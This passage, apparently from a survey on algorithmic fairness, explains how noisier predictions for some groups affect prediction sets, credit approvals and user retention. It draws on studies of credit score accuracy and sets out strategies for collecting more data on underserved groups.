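Suppose the clinic's model suggests which department each patient needs. In this invented example, its first choice is right for 90% of long-registered patients, and one of its first two choices is right for 97%. For new patients, those figures are 60% and 78%, and it takes three choices to reach 90%. Achieving 90% coverage for both groups would take one suggestion for long-registered patients and three for new ones. If every patient got two suggestions instead, the right department would be missing from 3% of the lists for long-registered patients and 22% of the lists for new ones. A nurse would see two departments in each case and could not tell from the length of the list that the one for a new patient was much less reliable.

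The harm from leaving the right answer out of a set depends on whether people can still choose it. In Cresswell and colleagues' trials, participants could see all the options and choose any of them, so they could ignore a set that left out the right answer. If the clinic only books appointments with the departments on the list, a new patient whose department is missing can't get the right one, and accuracy can't exceed coverage. The trials therefore give a good reason to look at set size when the list is advice, but little reason to drop the coverage requirement when a system acts on the list directly. Participants also saw the stated coverage level with each set, and that level would be wrong for the harder group if set sizes were equal across groups.

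Equal benefit can also be met while existing gaps remain, because it measures each group's improvement over its own results without help. If the sets help every group by the same amount, the gap between groups doesn't change. Sets that help nobody also score perfectly, so Liu and colleagues report how much accuracy improved as well.

Average set size can mislead even about which group gets shorter lists. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, show that it depends on both how hard a group's cases are and how many of each kind the group has. Suppose 80% of long-registered patients have routine problems, with lists averaging 1.2 departments, and the rest have complex problems, with lists averaging 3.0. Only 20% of new patients have routine problems, with lists averaging 1.1, and the rest have complex problems, with lists averaging 2.8. The overall averages are 1.56 and 2.46, so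 new patients appear worse off, although their lists are shorter for both kinds of problem. A clinic that made the averages equal would either lengthen lists for patients who don't need longer ones or shorten them for new patients with complex problems.

To check for this, Gao and colleagues reweight the people in each group so that the groups resemble each other in features such as the model's confidence, and then compare set sizes again. In a dataset of biographies, the gap in set size between women and men was opposite to the overall gap in 20 comparisons within occupations before reweighting, and in 2 afterward.

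Equal coverage can hide differences in the same way. In the biographies, calibrating separately for women and men still left a 16.1-point gap in coverage between them within one occupation. Gao and colleagues' method, Tilted Mondrian, shifts the scores within each occupation before calibrating by gender, which preserves the guaranteed coverage for women and for men overall. It cut the worst gap to 9.0 points and added only 0.012 labels to the average set.

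Small subgroups can gain a lot from this kind of adjustment. Suppose a subgroup makes up 5% of its group and has too little coverage, while 40% of the group has more coverage than the comparison group. Taking 1 point of coverage from the 40% can raise the subgroup's coverage by up to 8 points. Taking 1 point from the comparison group's matching subgroup as well can narrow the gap between the two subgroups by up to 9 points in total, the most that Gao and colleagues' bound allows. But this requires enough cases from the subgroup to measure its coverage.

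The two standards conflict most when one group is much harder to predict. More training examples from that group would reduce the conflict only if the group is hard to predict because it has too few of them. In that case, the lists for new patients would get shorter at the same coverage.

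## How noisier predictions widen economic gaps

A longer list of departments takes the nurse a few more minutes to check. But when a prediction decides who gets a loan or a job, a person can be turned down for being harder to predict. In the 1970s, economists described how this happens, using models of employers who have no prejudice but can't observe how good each applicant is.

### Scores pulled towards the average

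Edmund Phelps published an early model of this kind in 1972. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated it and questioned how much it could explain. Their employer sees a test score that equals the applicant's true ability plus a random error. The same arithmetic applies to a lender with a credit score. If true quality and the error both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of an applicant's quality is

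estimate = γ × score + (1 − γ) × group mean

Here γ is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the scores contain no error, γ is 1 and the lender uses each score unchanged. If they are mostly error, γ is close to 0 and everyone gets an estimate near the group's average. Fairall and Glinnan's rule for combining estimates from several sites applies the same weights to groups instead of people.

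Suppose two groups of applicants have the same distribution of true quality, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Score errors have a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2.2 in group B, so γ is 0.50 for A and 0.17 for B. An applicant who scores 2 gets an estimate of 1.0 in group A and 0.34 in group B. An applicant who scores −2 gets −1.0 in A and −0.34 in B, so noise helps low scorers in group B. The lender approves everyone whose estimate is above a bar.

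| Approval bar | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Share whose true quality is above the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 above the mean | 24% | 11% | 31% |
| At the mean | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 below the mean | 76% | 89% | 69% |

Group B's estimates bunch around the mean, so few of them clear a high bar and few fall below a low one. This means noise lowers a group's approvals when the lender rejects most people and raises them when it accepts most. With the low bar, the lender approves 78% of the people in group B whose true quality is too low, compared with 46% in group A, and some of these borrowers will take on debts they can't repay. With the high bar, it approves only 22% of the people in group B who deserve a loan, compared with 54% in group A.

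This assumes that the lender knows how noisy each group's scores are. If it applied group A's cutoff of 1 to everyone, it would approve 34% of group B, compared with 24% of group A. But those approved in group B would have an average quality of 0.45, against 0.92 in group A, and more of them would default. A predictor that correctly reports more uncertainty for group B lets the lender avoid those losses by cutting the group's approvals from 34% to 11%. So accurate uncertainty estimates can widen the gap in approvals, even before a lender withholds any predictions.

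### Objections from labour economics

Aigner and Cain pointed out that noise alone doesn't lower a group's average pay. If employers hire everybody and pay each worker their estimated productivity, high scorers in the group with noisier scores lose as much as its low scorers gain. Phelps had assumed that Black workers varied more in ability and that the test was equally noisy for everyone, which makes the test more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain found that greater reliability implausible, because the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students.

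A gap in average pay appears once employers hire only the workers they expect to be most able. In Aigner and Cain's most extreme case, Black and white workers are equally able, but a test measures white workers' ability perfectly and provides no information about Black workers' ability. If employers hire only people they expect to be better than average, half the white workers get jobs and none of the Black workers do. Aigner and Cain thought this model fitted college admissions better than the labour market, and they doubted that statistical theories explained much of the discrimination in pay. Mortgage lending is closer to college admissions, since lenders reject many applicants outright.

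A less accurate test can harm a group even when it passes both groups at the same rate. Borjas and Goldberg (1978), in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market*, give an example with four white and four Black applicants, with two qualified in each group. The test passes both qualified white applicants, but one qualified and one unqualified Black applicant. Employers who know this will pay Black workers less, because only half of those they hire can do the job. The qualified Black worker who passed earns less than an equally qualified white worker, and the other qualified Black applicant gets no job.

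Aigner and Cain also considered employers who dislike risk and so pay less when a worker's ability is uncertain. They expected the effect to be small, partly because large firms can spread the risk and the employers least bothered by it would bid up the underpaid group's wages. A lender has a reason to penalize uncertainty even if it doesn't mind risk. Suppose the lender knows that one borrower's log-odds of default are −3, which is a 5% chance. Another borrower's are equally likely to be −1 or −5, which average −3. The second borrower's chance of default is 14%, because the bad case adds far more risk than the good case removes.

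Some labour market evidence suggests that withholding information from employers can hurt the group this was meant to help. Public Citizen, in *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, summarizes research on bans on employers checking applicants' credit reports. The bans lowered job-finding rates for Black applicants by 7 to 16 log points (roughly 7% to 15%), and Black workers hired afterwards were 3 percentage points more likely to leave or lose the job. The researchers' explanation is that employers learned a good deal about Black applicants from credit reports, compared with what they would otherwise have assumed. The results for Hispanic and white applicants were less conclusive.

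### Credit scores of US mortgage applicants

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how much noisier credit scores are for some groups of US mortgage applicants. They linked TransUnion credit reports from 2009 to 2017, covering 50 million anonymized people, to property records, lender information and a marketing database. They classed the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income, inferred minority status from names and addresses, and combined all ethnic and racial minorities into one group.

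Credit reports don't record refusals, so Blattner and Nelson treated an inquiry by a mortgage lender as an application, and counted the applicant as refused if no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. They therefore also counted people as refused who had changed their minds or lost the house to another buyer. The measured approval rate depends on the period allowed. Among applications from the first half of each six-month data wave, it was 35% with one quarter and 46% with four.

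Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked instead at whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years. Among approved applicants, whose mortgage repayment could be observed, 42% of those who fell that far behind on other debts also fell behind on their mortgage. Only 35% of those who fell behind on their mortgage also fell that far behind on other debts. The substitute is therefore rough, and if it is rougher for one group than another, part of the measured gap comes from the substitute.

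Blattner and Nelson tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score. Its AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, 9% lower. It was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% lower. These percentages understate the gaps because random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5. The score's margin above 0.5 was 22% smaller for low-income applicants and 16% smaller for minority applicants.

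### Too few examples or too little in the file

There were fewer minority applicants, and US law forbids credit scores from using race, so the score might fit them poorly. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models on 364,979 applicants, about 23% of them from minorities, using up to 219 variables from the credit reports. They trained one model for everyone, a separate model for each group, and one model with the data reweighted so that both groups counted equally. The table shows the AUC for boosted decision trees and for the commercial score, tested on the same people.

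| | Commercial score | One model | Separate models | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.829 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.886 |
| Minority | 0.774 | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| Gap | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| Higher income | 0.830 | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.888 |
| Low income | 0.744 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.812 |
| Gap | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

Separate models and reweighting barely changed the gaps, but reweighting can't replace missing examples. Blattner and Nelson found better evidence that the data included enough minority applicants when they cut the non-minority sample to the size of the minority one. The AUC for non-minority applicants fell only from 0.887 to 0.884. The minority sample had over 80,000 applicants, and at that size both groups' learning curves were nearly flat.

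The credit files differed much more. The commercial score's AUC was 0.72 for people who had only ever had one or two accounts and 0.85 for people who had had 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to be in the first group. The score also worked less well for people with a serious past default (0.72, against 0.82 for people with a clean record) and for people who had never had a mortgage.

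Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types by thickness, past default and whether they included a mortgage. Differences in how common each type was explained 46% of the AUC gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income ones. Thin files with a serious default were more than twice as common among minority applicants as among others (24% against 11%), but thin files with a clean record were about equally common (14% against 15%), so thin files alone do not explain the whole effect. Both kinds were more common among low-income applicants, and thin files of any kind made up 69% of their files, against 33% for higher-income applicants.

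The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. In thin, clean files, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority ones. Blattner and Nelson suspected that minority borrowers might use payday lenders, who don't report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday-loan records to the models didn't narrow the gap. Their other explanation is that a first default is harder to predict for people whose incomes are less stable. If so, this difference in accuracy comes from noise, and some of the gap would remain even with long credit files.

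### From noise to refusals

To estimate the harm from this noise, Blattner and Nelson fitted a model of a lender who sees the credit score and one more signal, which represents everything else the lender knows. The lender combines them using the formula above and approves applicants whose estimate is above a threshold. The model has to match each group's approval rate, scores and defaults, including the default rate of borrowers who barely qualified for a loan.

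Blattner and Nelson identified borrowers at the margin of approval through the Community Reinvestment Act, under which US regulators examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas. Banks tend to lend more just before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and three go bad, the default rate at the margin is 30%. The estimated rate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, which suggests that lenders held both groups to a similar standard. The estimate for low-income borrowers, 13.8%, has a standard error of 7.9 points, so it could be far off.

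In the fitted model, the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, and 1.2 times as large for low-income applicants as for higher-income ones. Blattner and Nelson then reduced the noise for each of these groups to the level of its comparison group, leaving true risk unchanged. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, compared with 54.5% for non-minority applicants, so the gap shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1. The approval rate for low-income applicants rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%, which shrank their gap from 17.8 points to 17.0. The paper's headline finding that equal precision would remove about half of the disparity in approvals therefore applies to minority applicants but not to low-income ones.

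The 2.2 is a ratio between two quite small amounts of noise. The variance of the noise was 2.46 for minority applicants and 0.50 for others, while the variance of true risk was about 16 and 29. γ is therefore 0.87 and 0.98, compared with 0.17 and 0.50 in the example with groups A and B. If both groups had the same average quality and the bar were half a standard deviation above the mean, a lender using the fitted values would approve 30% of minority applicants and 31% of others. The pull towards the mean therefore can't be the main reason why approvals rose by 8 points.

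Most of the rise in approvals comes from lenders lowering the bar for approval. In the model, competition drives lenders' profits to zero, so when better scores remove bad loans, lenders can accept riskier applicants and still break even. The published error rates imply that about 38% of minority applicants truly cleared the bar before the scores improved and about 46% afterwards, although nobody's true risk had changed. If lenders had kept the old bar, approvals would have risen by less than one percentage point. The estimate depends on lenders passing the whole gain on as extra approvals. Real lenders might keep some of it as profit or lower their interest rates, and Blattner and Nelson deliberately left prices out.

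The results also depend heavily on the assumption that risk follows a normal distribution, because the model uses it to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. The fitted values imply that about 60% of refused non-minority applicants would have fallen behind on a mortgage. That looks too high. In the credit reports, 48% of all refused applicants fell at least 30 days behind on any of their other debts, and approved applicants fell behind on mortgages much less often than on other debts (6% against 20%).

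Two rows of the results also probably have the wrong labels. Reducing the noise for one group should not change the other group's error rates, but for both comparison groups, the shares of wrong refusals and wrong approvals exactly swap between the original case and the equal-noise case. As printed, better scores raise the share of refused low-income applicants who should have got a loan from 6.2% to 8.6%, which makes little sense. With the labels exchanged, it falls to 5.5%. For minority applicants, both kinds of error fall substantially with either labelling.

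### Whether a better model would be enough

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, say their findings contradict Blattner and Nelson's. Using Experian credit files for a panel of a million US households from 2004 to 2015, they combined a neural network with boosted trees to predict whether a person would fall 90 days behind on any debt in the next two years. The model used only information that the law allows in credit scores, and they trained it on one quarter's data and tested it on data from two years later. Its average AUC was about 91%, against 85% for a widely used credit score, and the improvement was largest for young, low-income and minority borrowers.

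They attribute the improvement to better use of poor data, such as thin files and files with past defaults. The conventional score gives a weight of 15% to the length of credit history and 10% each to new credit and the mix of accounts. Their model gives these factors 8%, 5% and 5% respectively, and gives the amount owed 49% instead of 30%. Young and poor borrowers often have short histories and several recent applications, so they moved up the ranking. The credit files contain postcodes but not race, so the results for minorities compare neighbourhoods rather than individuals.

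The two studies disagree less than Albanesi and Vamossy suggest. In Blattner and Nelson's table, replacing the commercial score with boosted trees raised the AUC by 0.066 for minority applicants and 0.058 for others. The better model helped minority applicants slightly more, which agrees with Albanesi and Vamossy's finding, but left about 85% of the AUC gap between the groups. Better models can also correct scores that are too low on average for some borrowers, which AUC within a group doesn't measure. We can learn little from either study about people without a usable file. Albanesi and Vamossy cite an official estimate that 11% of US consumers have no score at all, most of them young, poor or from minorities.

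### Refusals that keep a file thin

A person who is refused a loan doesn't get the account that would have made the next prediction more accurate. Blattner and Nelson call this possibility credit score hysteresis, after the economists' term for unemployment that persists because of past unemployment. They propose it as a consequence of their results. Their data support two parts of it, that thin files give less accurate scores and that applicants from groups with thinner files get fewer loans. But they did not follow refused applicants to see whether their files stayed thinner than those of similar people who got a loan.

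To extend the earlier example, suppose each past account gives the lender an independent reading of the borrower, so the error variance is 4.84 divided by the number of accounts. If the approval bar is 0.5 above the mean, the lender approves 11% of people with one account, 18% of people with two and 24% of people with five. The 89% of one-account applicants who are rejected can reapply, but with the same file they will get the same score and be rejected again.

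This makes a gap last but doesn't widen it. A second account cuts the error variance from 4.84 to 2.42, while a sixth cuts it only from 0.97 to 0.81. The average noise therefore falls faster in the thin-file group, even though fewer people in that group get a new account. The gap in noise would grow only if something else happened, such as old accounts dropping off the files of people who can't get new ones.

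Lenders also learn only from the people they approve. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that banks could approve some applicants with relatively low scores and see who repays. That would add to both the lender's data and the borrowers' credit files.

### Users who leave

A similar loop can form when a service learns from its own users. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) analyses a model that is retrained each period on its current users. Each period, a fixed number of people from each group join and some existing users leave. The higher the model's error for a group, the larger the share of that group's users who leave.

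In an invented example, a group with n users has an error rate of 0.05 + 5/√n, and the same share of its users leave each period. Each period, 100 people join a small group and 1,000 join a large one. A group stops growing when as many people leave as join, which happens when 0.05n + 5√n equals 100 for the small group and 1,000 for the large one.

| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| People joining each period | 100 | 1,000 |
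| Error rate in the first period | 55% | 21% |
| Users in the long run | 292 | 10,000 |
| Error rate in the long run | 34% | 10% |

The large group has ten times as many people joining but ends up with 34 times as many users. The small group's error rate falls from 55% to 34%, yet the group still falls further behind. If the service trains only on current data, buying a one-off batch of extra examples would help only temporarily. With 10,000 examples, the small group's error would fall to 10%, but the group would gradually return to 292 users as the batch went out of use.

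The result changes if the service keeps its old data. The small group would then add at least 100 examples each period, so within 100 periods it would have 10,000 examples and an error rate of 10% or less. Both groups' error rates would keep falling towards 5%, and the groups would approach 2,000 and 20,000 users, returning to a ratio of ten to one. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that each model learns only from current users. That assumption suits a service whose data go stale quickly, but it makes the loop stronger than it would be for a service that keeps its old data.

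### Equal groups that drift apart

In the invented example, a group's errors depend only on its own size. Hashimoto and colleagues also show that two groups of equal size can become unequal when they share a model. Suppose the model must predict a single number for two groups whose true values are −1 and 1, and users are more likely to leave when their squared error is larger. When the groups are the same size, the best prediction is 0 and both groups have the same error. If the second group grows by chance to 51% of users, the best prediction moves to 0.02. The second group's error falls slightly, the first group's rises, and in the next round the second group makes up 51.1% of users. With the leaving rate that Hashimoto and colleagues use, the imbalance grows by about 10% a round until the model serves one group almost exclusively.

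Equality between groups is provably unstable if changes in the mix of users strongly affect each group's errors and users react strongly to errors. In a simulated classification task, two equal groups started with similar, high accuracy, but in most runs one of them rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds.

Their remedy is related to group DRO but needs no group labels. During training, the model ignores every case whose loss is below a cutoff and penalizes the others by the square of the amount above it, so any group with large losses gets more weight. This kept accuracy for both groups in the simulation at about 80%. But cases can also have large losses because they are noisy, and then the extra weight does not help. Hashimoto and colleagues say that noisy data weaken the method's guarantee and that the method is unsuitable for loan decisions.

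The new method was also tested with workers recruited online. Each retyped ten tweets using a simple autocomplete system, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The systems were trained on 366,361 tweets, with African-American English making up between 10% and 90% of the data. Among workers who typed African-American English tweets, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who said they would keep using the system from 70% to 85%.

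Hashimoto and colleagues put the answers from 1,000 real people into their equations and calculated how many users each group would have after many rounds. Nobody left a real service, and the workers copied tweets in a dialect that they may not have spoken. The test supports the claim that people are less willing to use a system that works badly for them, but it doesn't show that their leaving made a later system worse.

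Closing the gap in some other measure may not stop the loop. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows, again in a model, that common fairness rules can make the smaller group shrink faster. Equalizing losses keeps the groups in balance if people leave because of their losses, but it may not if they leave for another reason. The designer therefore has to know why users leave before choosing what to equalize.

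### Evidence from languages

Researchers can look for part of this loop across countries by studying language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how these models do worse in languages with little text online. In one study it cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture.

Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, used Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries and economies to test whether use is lower where the main language has little data. In 2025 the share was 9.9% in those countries and 21.3% elsewhere. Most of that difference was associated with income, electricity, internet access and age. After adjusting for these, they estimated that the share in countries with little language data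 was 2.1 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, or about 20% of the actual share (95% interval 4% to 38%).

The estimate is fragile. Weighting the comparison countries to resemble the others left an effective sample of only about 21, and two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just included zero. Countries with few users may also differ in ways the adjustment left out, such as schooling. The classification gives each country only one main language, so Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo count as having plenty of data, although many people there speak languages with hardly any. Such errors would probably make the estimated effect too small.

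Even if the effect is real, it is only half of the loop, in which poor service keeps users away. The other half, in which missing users lead to worse models, is weaker here than for an autocomplete service, because language models learn mostly from text on the web and not from their users. People who don't use a chatbot in their own language can still write online in it. Misra and colleagues also tested directly for widening by comparing the gaps in 2024 and 2025, and found a change of 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. One year is too short to rule out a slow loop, and they say that data from a longer period would be needed to tell whether the gap is growing.

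There is little evidence at the level of individual users. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) notes that most research on language and chatbots relies on laboratory benchmarks or interfaces built for research, and that few studies look at which languages people use with the main AI products. To observe the whole loop, researchers would need to track a service's error rates and how many users left in each group over several rounds of retraining, and to know which users' data went into each new model.

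## Collecting more data for the groups that lack it

Borrowers who are refused loans keep short credit histories, and dissatisfied users stop supplying data, so a shortage of data can outlast whatever caused it. An organisation can end the shortage by collecting more data, but what it should collect depends on why the group's errors are large. If the clinic has seen too few new patients, it needs data on more of them. If their records are incomplete, it needs the missing fields, such as notes from previous doctors. If their visits are hard to predict even from complete records, only a feature that nobody has recorded yet could help.

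### What more examples are worth

Suppose the clinic's error rate for new patients is 0.10 + 2/√n, where n is the number of new patients in the training data. The error is 0.20 with 400 patients, 0.15 with 1,600 and 0.125 with 6,400. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the second term, but the error always stays above 0.10. The first 1,200 extra patients reduce the error by 5 percentage points and the next 4,800 reduce it by only 2.5, so each patient in the later batch reduces it by an eighth as much on average. Reaching an error of 0.11 would take 40,000 patients.

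Better records can lower the 0.10. Suppose notes from previous doctors would reduce it to 0.06 and leave the other term unchanged. With 400 patients, the error would fall from 0.20 to 0.16. Without the notes, the clinic would need about 700 more patients to get the same improvement. With 6,400 patients, the notes would bring the error to 0.085, which extra patients alone could not achieve because the error would stay above 0.10. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of the notes, because a model with more fields also needs more patients to fit it.

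Alloula and colleagues suggest measuring how far apart groups lie in an existing model's representation before spending money on balancing the data. They tried this on two general chest X-ray models, each trained on over a million images. Images from different views and procedures lay further apart than images of different demographic groups. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by 2 or 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. For these models, money for demographic balance would be better spent on more or better images of any kind.

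### Dividing a budget between groups

A clinic that can afford 10,000 training examples has to decide how many should come from each group. Rolf and colleagues derived the split that gives the lowest average error over the whole population. If every group's learning curve has the form α n^(−β) + δ with the same β, the number of examples from each group should be proportional to

(sα)^(1/(1 + β))

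where s is the group's share of the population. The floor δ drops out because more examples can't change it. The table applies the formula to two groups with the clinic's curve (α = 2, β = 0.5), one with 10% of the population and the other with 90%.

| Split of 10,000 examples | Examples from the small group | Error, small group | Error, large group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population share | 1,000 | 0.163 | 0.121 | 0.125 |
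| Lowest average error | 1,877 | 0.146 | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| Equal numbers | 5,000 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.128 |

The split that minimises average error gives the small group nearly twice its population share, because additional examples still reduce that group's error quickly. Sampling each group by its population share therefore doesn't maximise overall accuracy. Average error varies little between the rows. Compared with sampling by population share, sampling equal numbers from each group raises average error by 0.3 points and cuts the small group's error by 3.5 points.

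In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that many mixes of training data give about the same accuracy as a balanced one. They used a theoretical model with four groups and calculated accuracy on a balanced test population for about 118,000 mixes. The fully balanced mix reached 92.1%, and a tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%. A buyer of data can therefore stop well short of balance and lose little accuracy. The paper shows how to calculate which change in the mix would raise accuracy fastest, and that change often doesn't bring the mix closer to balance.

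Another rule is to collect each new example from the group with the worst current performance, as *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) proposes. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) also directs a fixed budget towards the worst-off group. This works when that group has too few examples, but not when it is just hard to predict. Suppose a noisy group has 6,400 examples and an error that more data can't bring below 0.20, while a small group has 400 examples and a minimum error of 0.10. Their current errors are 0.225 and 0.20, so the rule selects the noisy group. Collecting 1,200 more examples there would cut its error by 0.002, while collecting them from the small group would cut that group's error by 0.05.

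*Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes spending each batch of the budget where it would improve performance most. In its example, a researcher has $1,000 to label satellite images from four countries. An image costs $2 in the third country and $1 elsewhere, and images from one country help somewhat with the others. Buying 200 images from each country gives an average performance score of 18.8. Buying 500 each from the first and fourth countries and none from the other two gives the highest average, 21.4, but lowers the third country's score from 19.5 to 17.3. Groups often lack data because they are expensive to reach, and a budget that maximises average performance will keep leaving them out unless the researcher gives them extra weight, which the method allows.

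Sometimes the buyer can choose only where to recruit people, not which group they belong to. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, imagine spending $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. A measurement costs $1 at an urban clinic, where 80% of patients are active, and $2 at a rural clinic whose patients match the state. The best plan is to buy 424 rural and 152 urban measurements, average the active and inactive people separately, and weight the two averages by population share. By Harding and colleagues' formula, this is worth 529 measurements from a sample that matches the state, only 6% more than the 500 that the whole budget would buy at the rural clinic. If the aim is instead to estimate each group's own average, the same formula gives about 600 urban and 200 rural measurements.

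Most of these rules need learning curves, which the buyer has to estimate from a pilot sample. Rolf and colleagues simulated this by fitting curves to 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, then choosing the next sample to lower the larger of the two genres' errors. Over ten trials, the larger error was smaller than with equal numbers or population shares, and the overall error was no higher. But the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 4% when the new sample was the size of the pilot, and from almost nothing to 82% when it was eight times larger. It is safer to buy in small batches and re-estimate the curves after each.

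### Choosing what else to record

When a group's records are thin or missing features, the data buyer has to choose which field to add. *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (2021) warns against choosing the field that most narrows the gap between groups, because that field may be useless for both. Its method instead adds the field that most improves AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, for the group where AUC is lower. The gap can still widen if the new field helps the other group more.

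An organisation can also collect more information about some people than others. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) describes two ways to do this. The organisation can set an amount of information for each group, or it can decide person by person as the information comes in.

*Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to loans. In its example, a lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. Each loan costs $400, and an extra check on an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have good credit histories, and a loan to any of them has a social value of $750. The other eight have no formal history, and a loan to one of them has an average social value of $500. A check, perhaps of phone and electricity bills, would show that a loan is worth $1,000 for about half of the eight and nothing for the rest. Without checks,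 the lender makes five loans worth $3,750 in total, all to people with histories. If it checks all eight, it has enough money left for four loans worth $4,000 in total, all to people without histories.

The advantage disappears if a check costs more than about $67. The five people with histories also lose their loans, because the budget is fixed.

### Reich's theorem and affirmative information

Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, gives a more general reason to collect data on a disadvantaged group. Suppose people in one group are less likely to repay on average than people in another, and the lender can't predict perfectly. Reich asks when creditworthy people in the two groups can have the same chance of a loan. The answer follows from an identity that holds within each group:

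chance of a loan if creditworthy = share of approved people who repay × approval rate ÷ share of the group who would repay

In an invented example, 80% of the higher group and 60% of the lower group would repay a loan, and the lender approves 70% of the higher group and 52.5% of the lower. Each group gets loans in proportion to its creditworthy members. If 95% of approved people in the higher group repay and 90% in the lower group do, a creditworthy person in the higher group has an 83% chance of a loan, compared with 79% in the lower group. The lender can close this gap by approving about 55.4% of the lower group, which is more than that group's proportional share, or by predicting repayment in the lower group more accurately, so that 95% of the people it approves there repay.

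Suppose a lender wants creditworthy applicants in the lower group to have at least the same chance of a loan as those in the higher group. Reich's Theorem 1 proves that, unless the lower group is over-represented among approvals, its approvals must be at least as accurate as the higher group's and its refusals more accurate. If the lender also wants applicants who would not repay to have at least the same chance in the lower group, that group must be over-represented, however good the data. Reich thinks lenders usually don't need to meet this second condition.

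Hiding an applicant's group from the lender doesn't help. In Reich's model, the score is the best estimate from an applicant's finances, which account for the average difference between the groups. Scores are therefore still pulled towards the group's mean, as in Aigner and Cain's model. The table uses values from Reich's plots, with group means of 0 and −1, and counts anyone with a true quality above 0 as creditworthy.

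| Creditworthy applicants who get a loan | Approval bar at 1 | Approval bar at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher group, score explains half the variance in quality | 29% | 97% |
| Lower group, score explains half | 9% | 88% |
| Lower group, score explains four-fifths | 23% | 98% |

Better data on the lower group closes most of the gap when the threshold is high. Reich calls this "affirmative information", an alternative to affirmative action, which lowers the threshold for the group.

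Reich used a US Census survey to predict whether people would report paying their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93% of people with education beyond high school reported paying, as did 89% of the others. With a score based on assets, debts and income, less-educated people who paid their bills were less likely to be approved at every cutoff than more-educated people who paid theirs. Reich then built a score for the less-educated group that also used details such as food security, family structure and use of social programmes.

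At a fixed cutoff, affirmative action raised the approval chances of creditworthy people in the less-educated group more than the richer data did, but a smaller share of the loans would have been repaid. When Reich let the lender choose the most profitable cutoffs, the richer data helped the less-educated group more than affirmative action did, except where bad loans cost the lender little. The more-educated group's chances barely changed with the richer data. Under affirmative action, the lender raised its standards elsewhere, and the two groups' chances converged to a level between the original two. When most applicants get loans, better data can also move some people below the cutoff.

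The mean squared error for the less-educated group fell only slightly, from 0.098 to 0.092. Since 89% of the group paid, predicting an 89% chance of payment for everyone in it would also give an error of about 0.098, so assets, debts and income alone were almost useless for predicting who in this group would pay. With the richer survey answers, the predictor still explained only about 6% of the variation. Those answers came from a government survey, and a lender may not be able to ask about food security or get honest answers if it does.

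### Rent and other new data in US credit scores

US credit files include mortgage payments but usually not rent. Two newer credit scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, can count rent if someone reports it to the credit bureaus. They also use trended data, which shows how a person's balances have changed over time. Neither score uses data from an applicant's bank account, so a lender who wants to see the income and spending recorded there has to request it separately. In the opinion piece *BNPL, Rent and Trended Data are Reshaping How Borrowers are Judged*, Raynaud (2026) describes rent reports, trended data and buy-now-pay-later loans as changing mortgage underwriting.

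By late 2026 mortgage lenders were adopting the new scores, but slowly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, had set pricing for VantageScore 4.0. FICO 10T was still pending at both companies and on track for adoption in 2027 at the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages (Sinnock, 2026, *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*). More than 70 lenders had signed up for FICO 10T by July (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*).

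Investors were more cautious. The ratings agency Fitch will rate a pool of mortgages if no more than 10% of it relies on scores other than the classic FICO score (Nunes, 2026, *As new credit score models hit RMBS, investors want performance data*).

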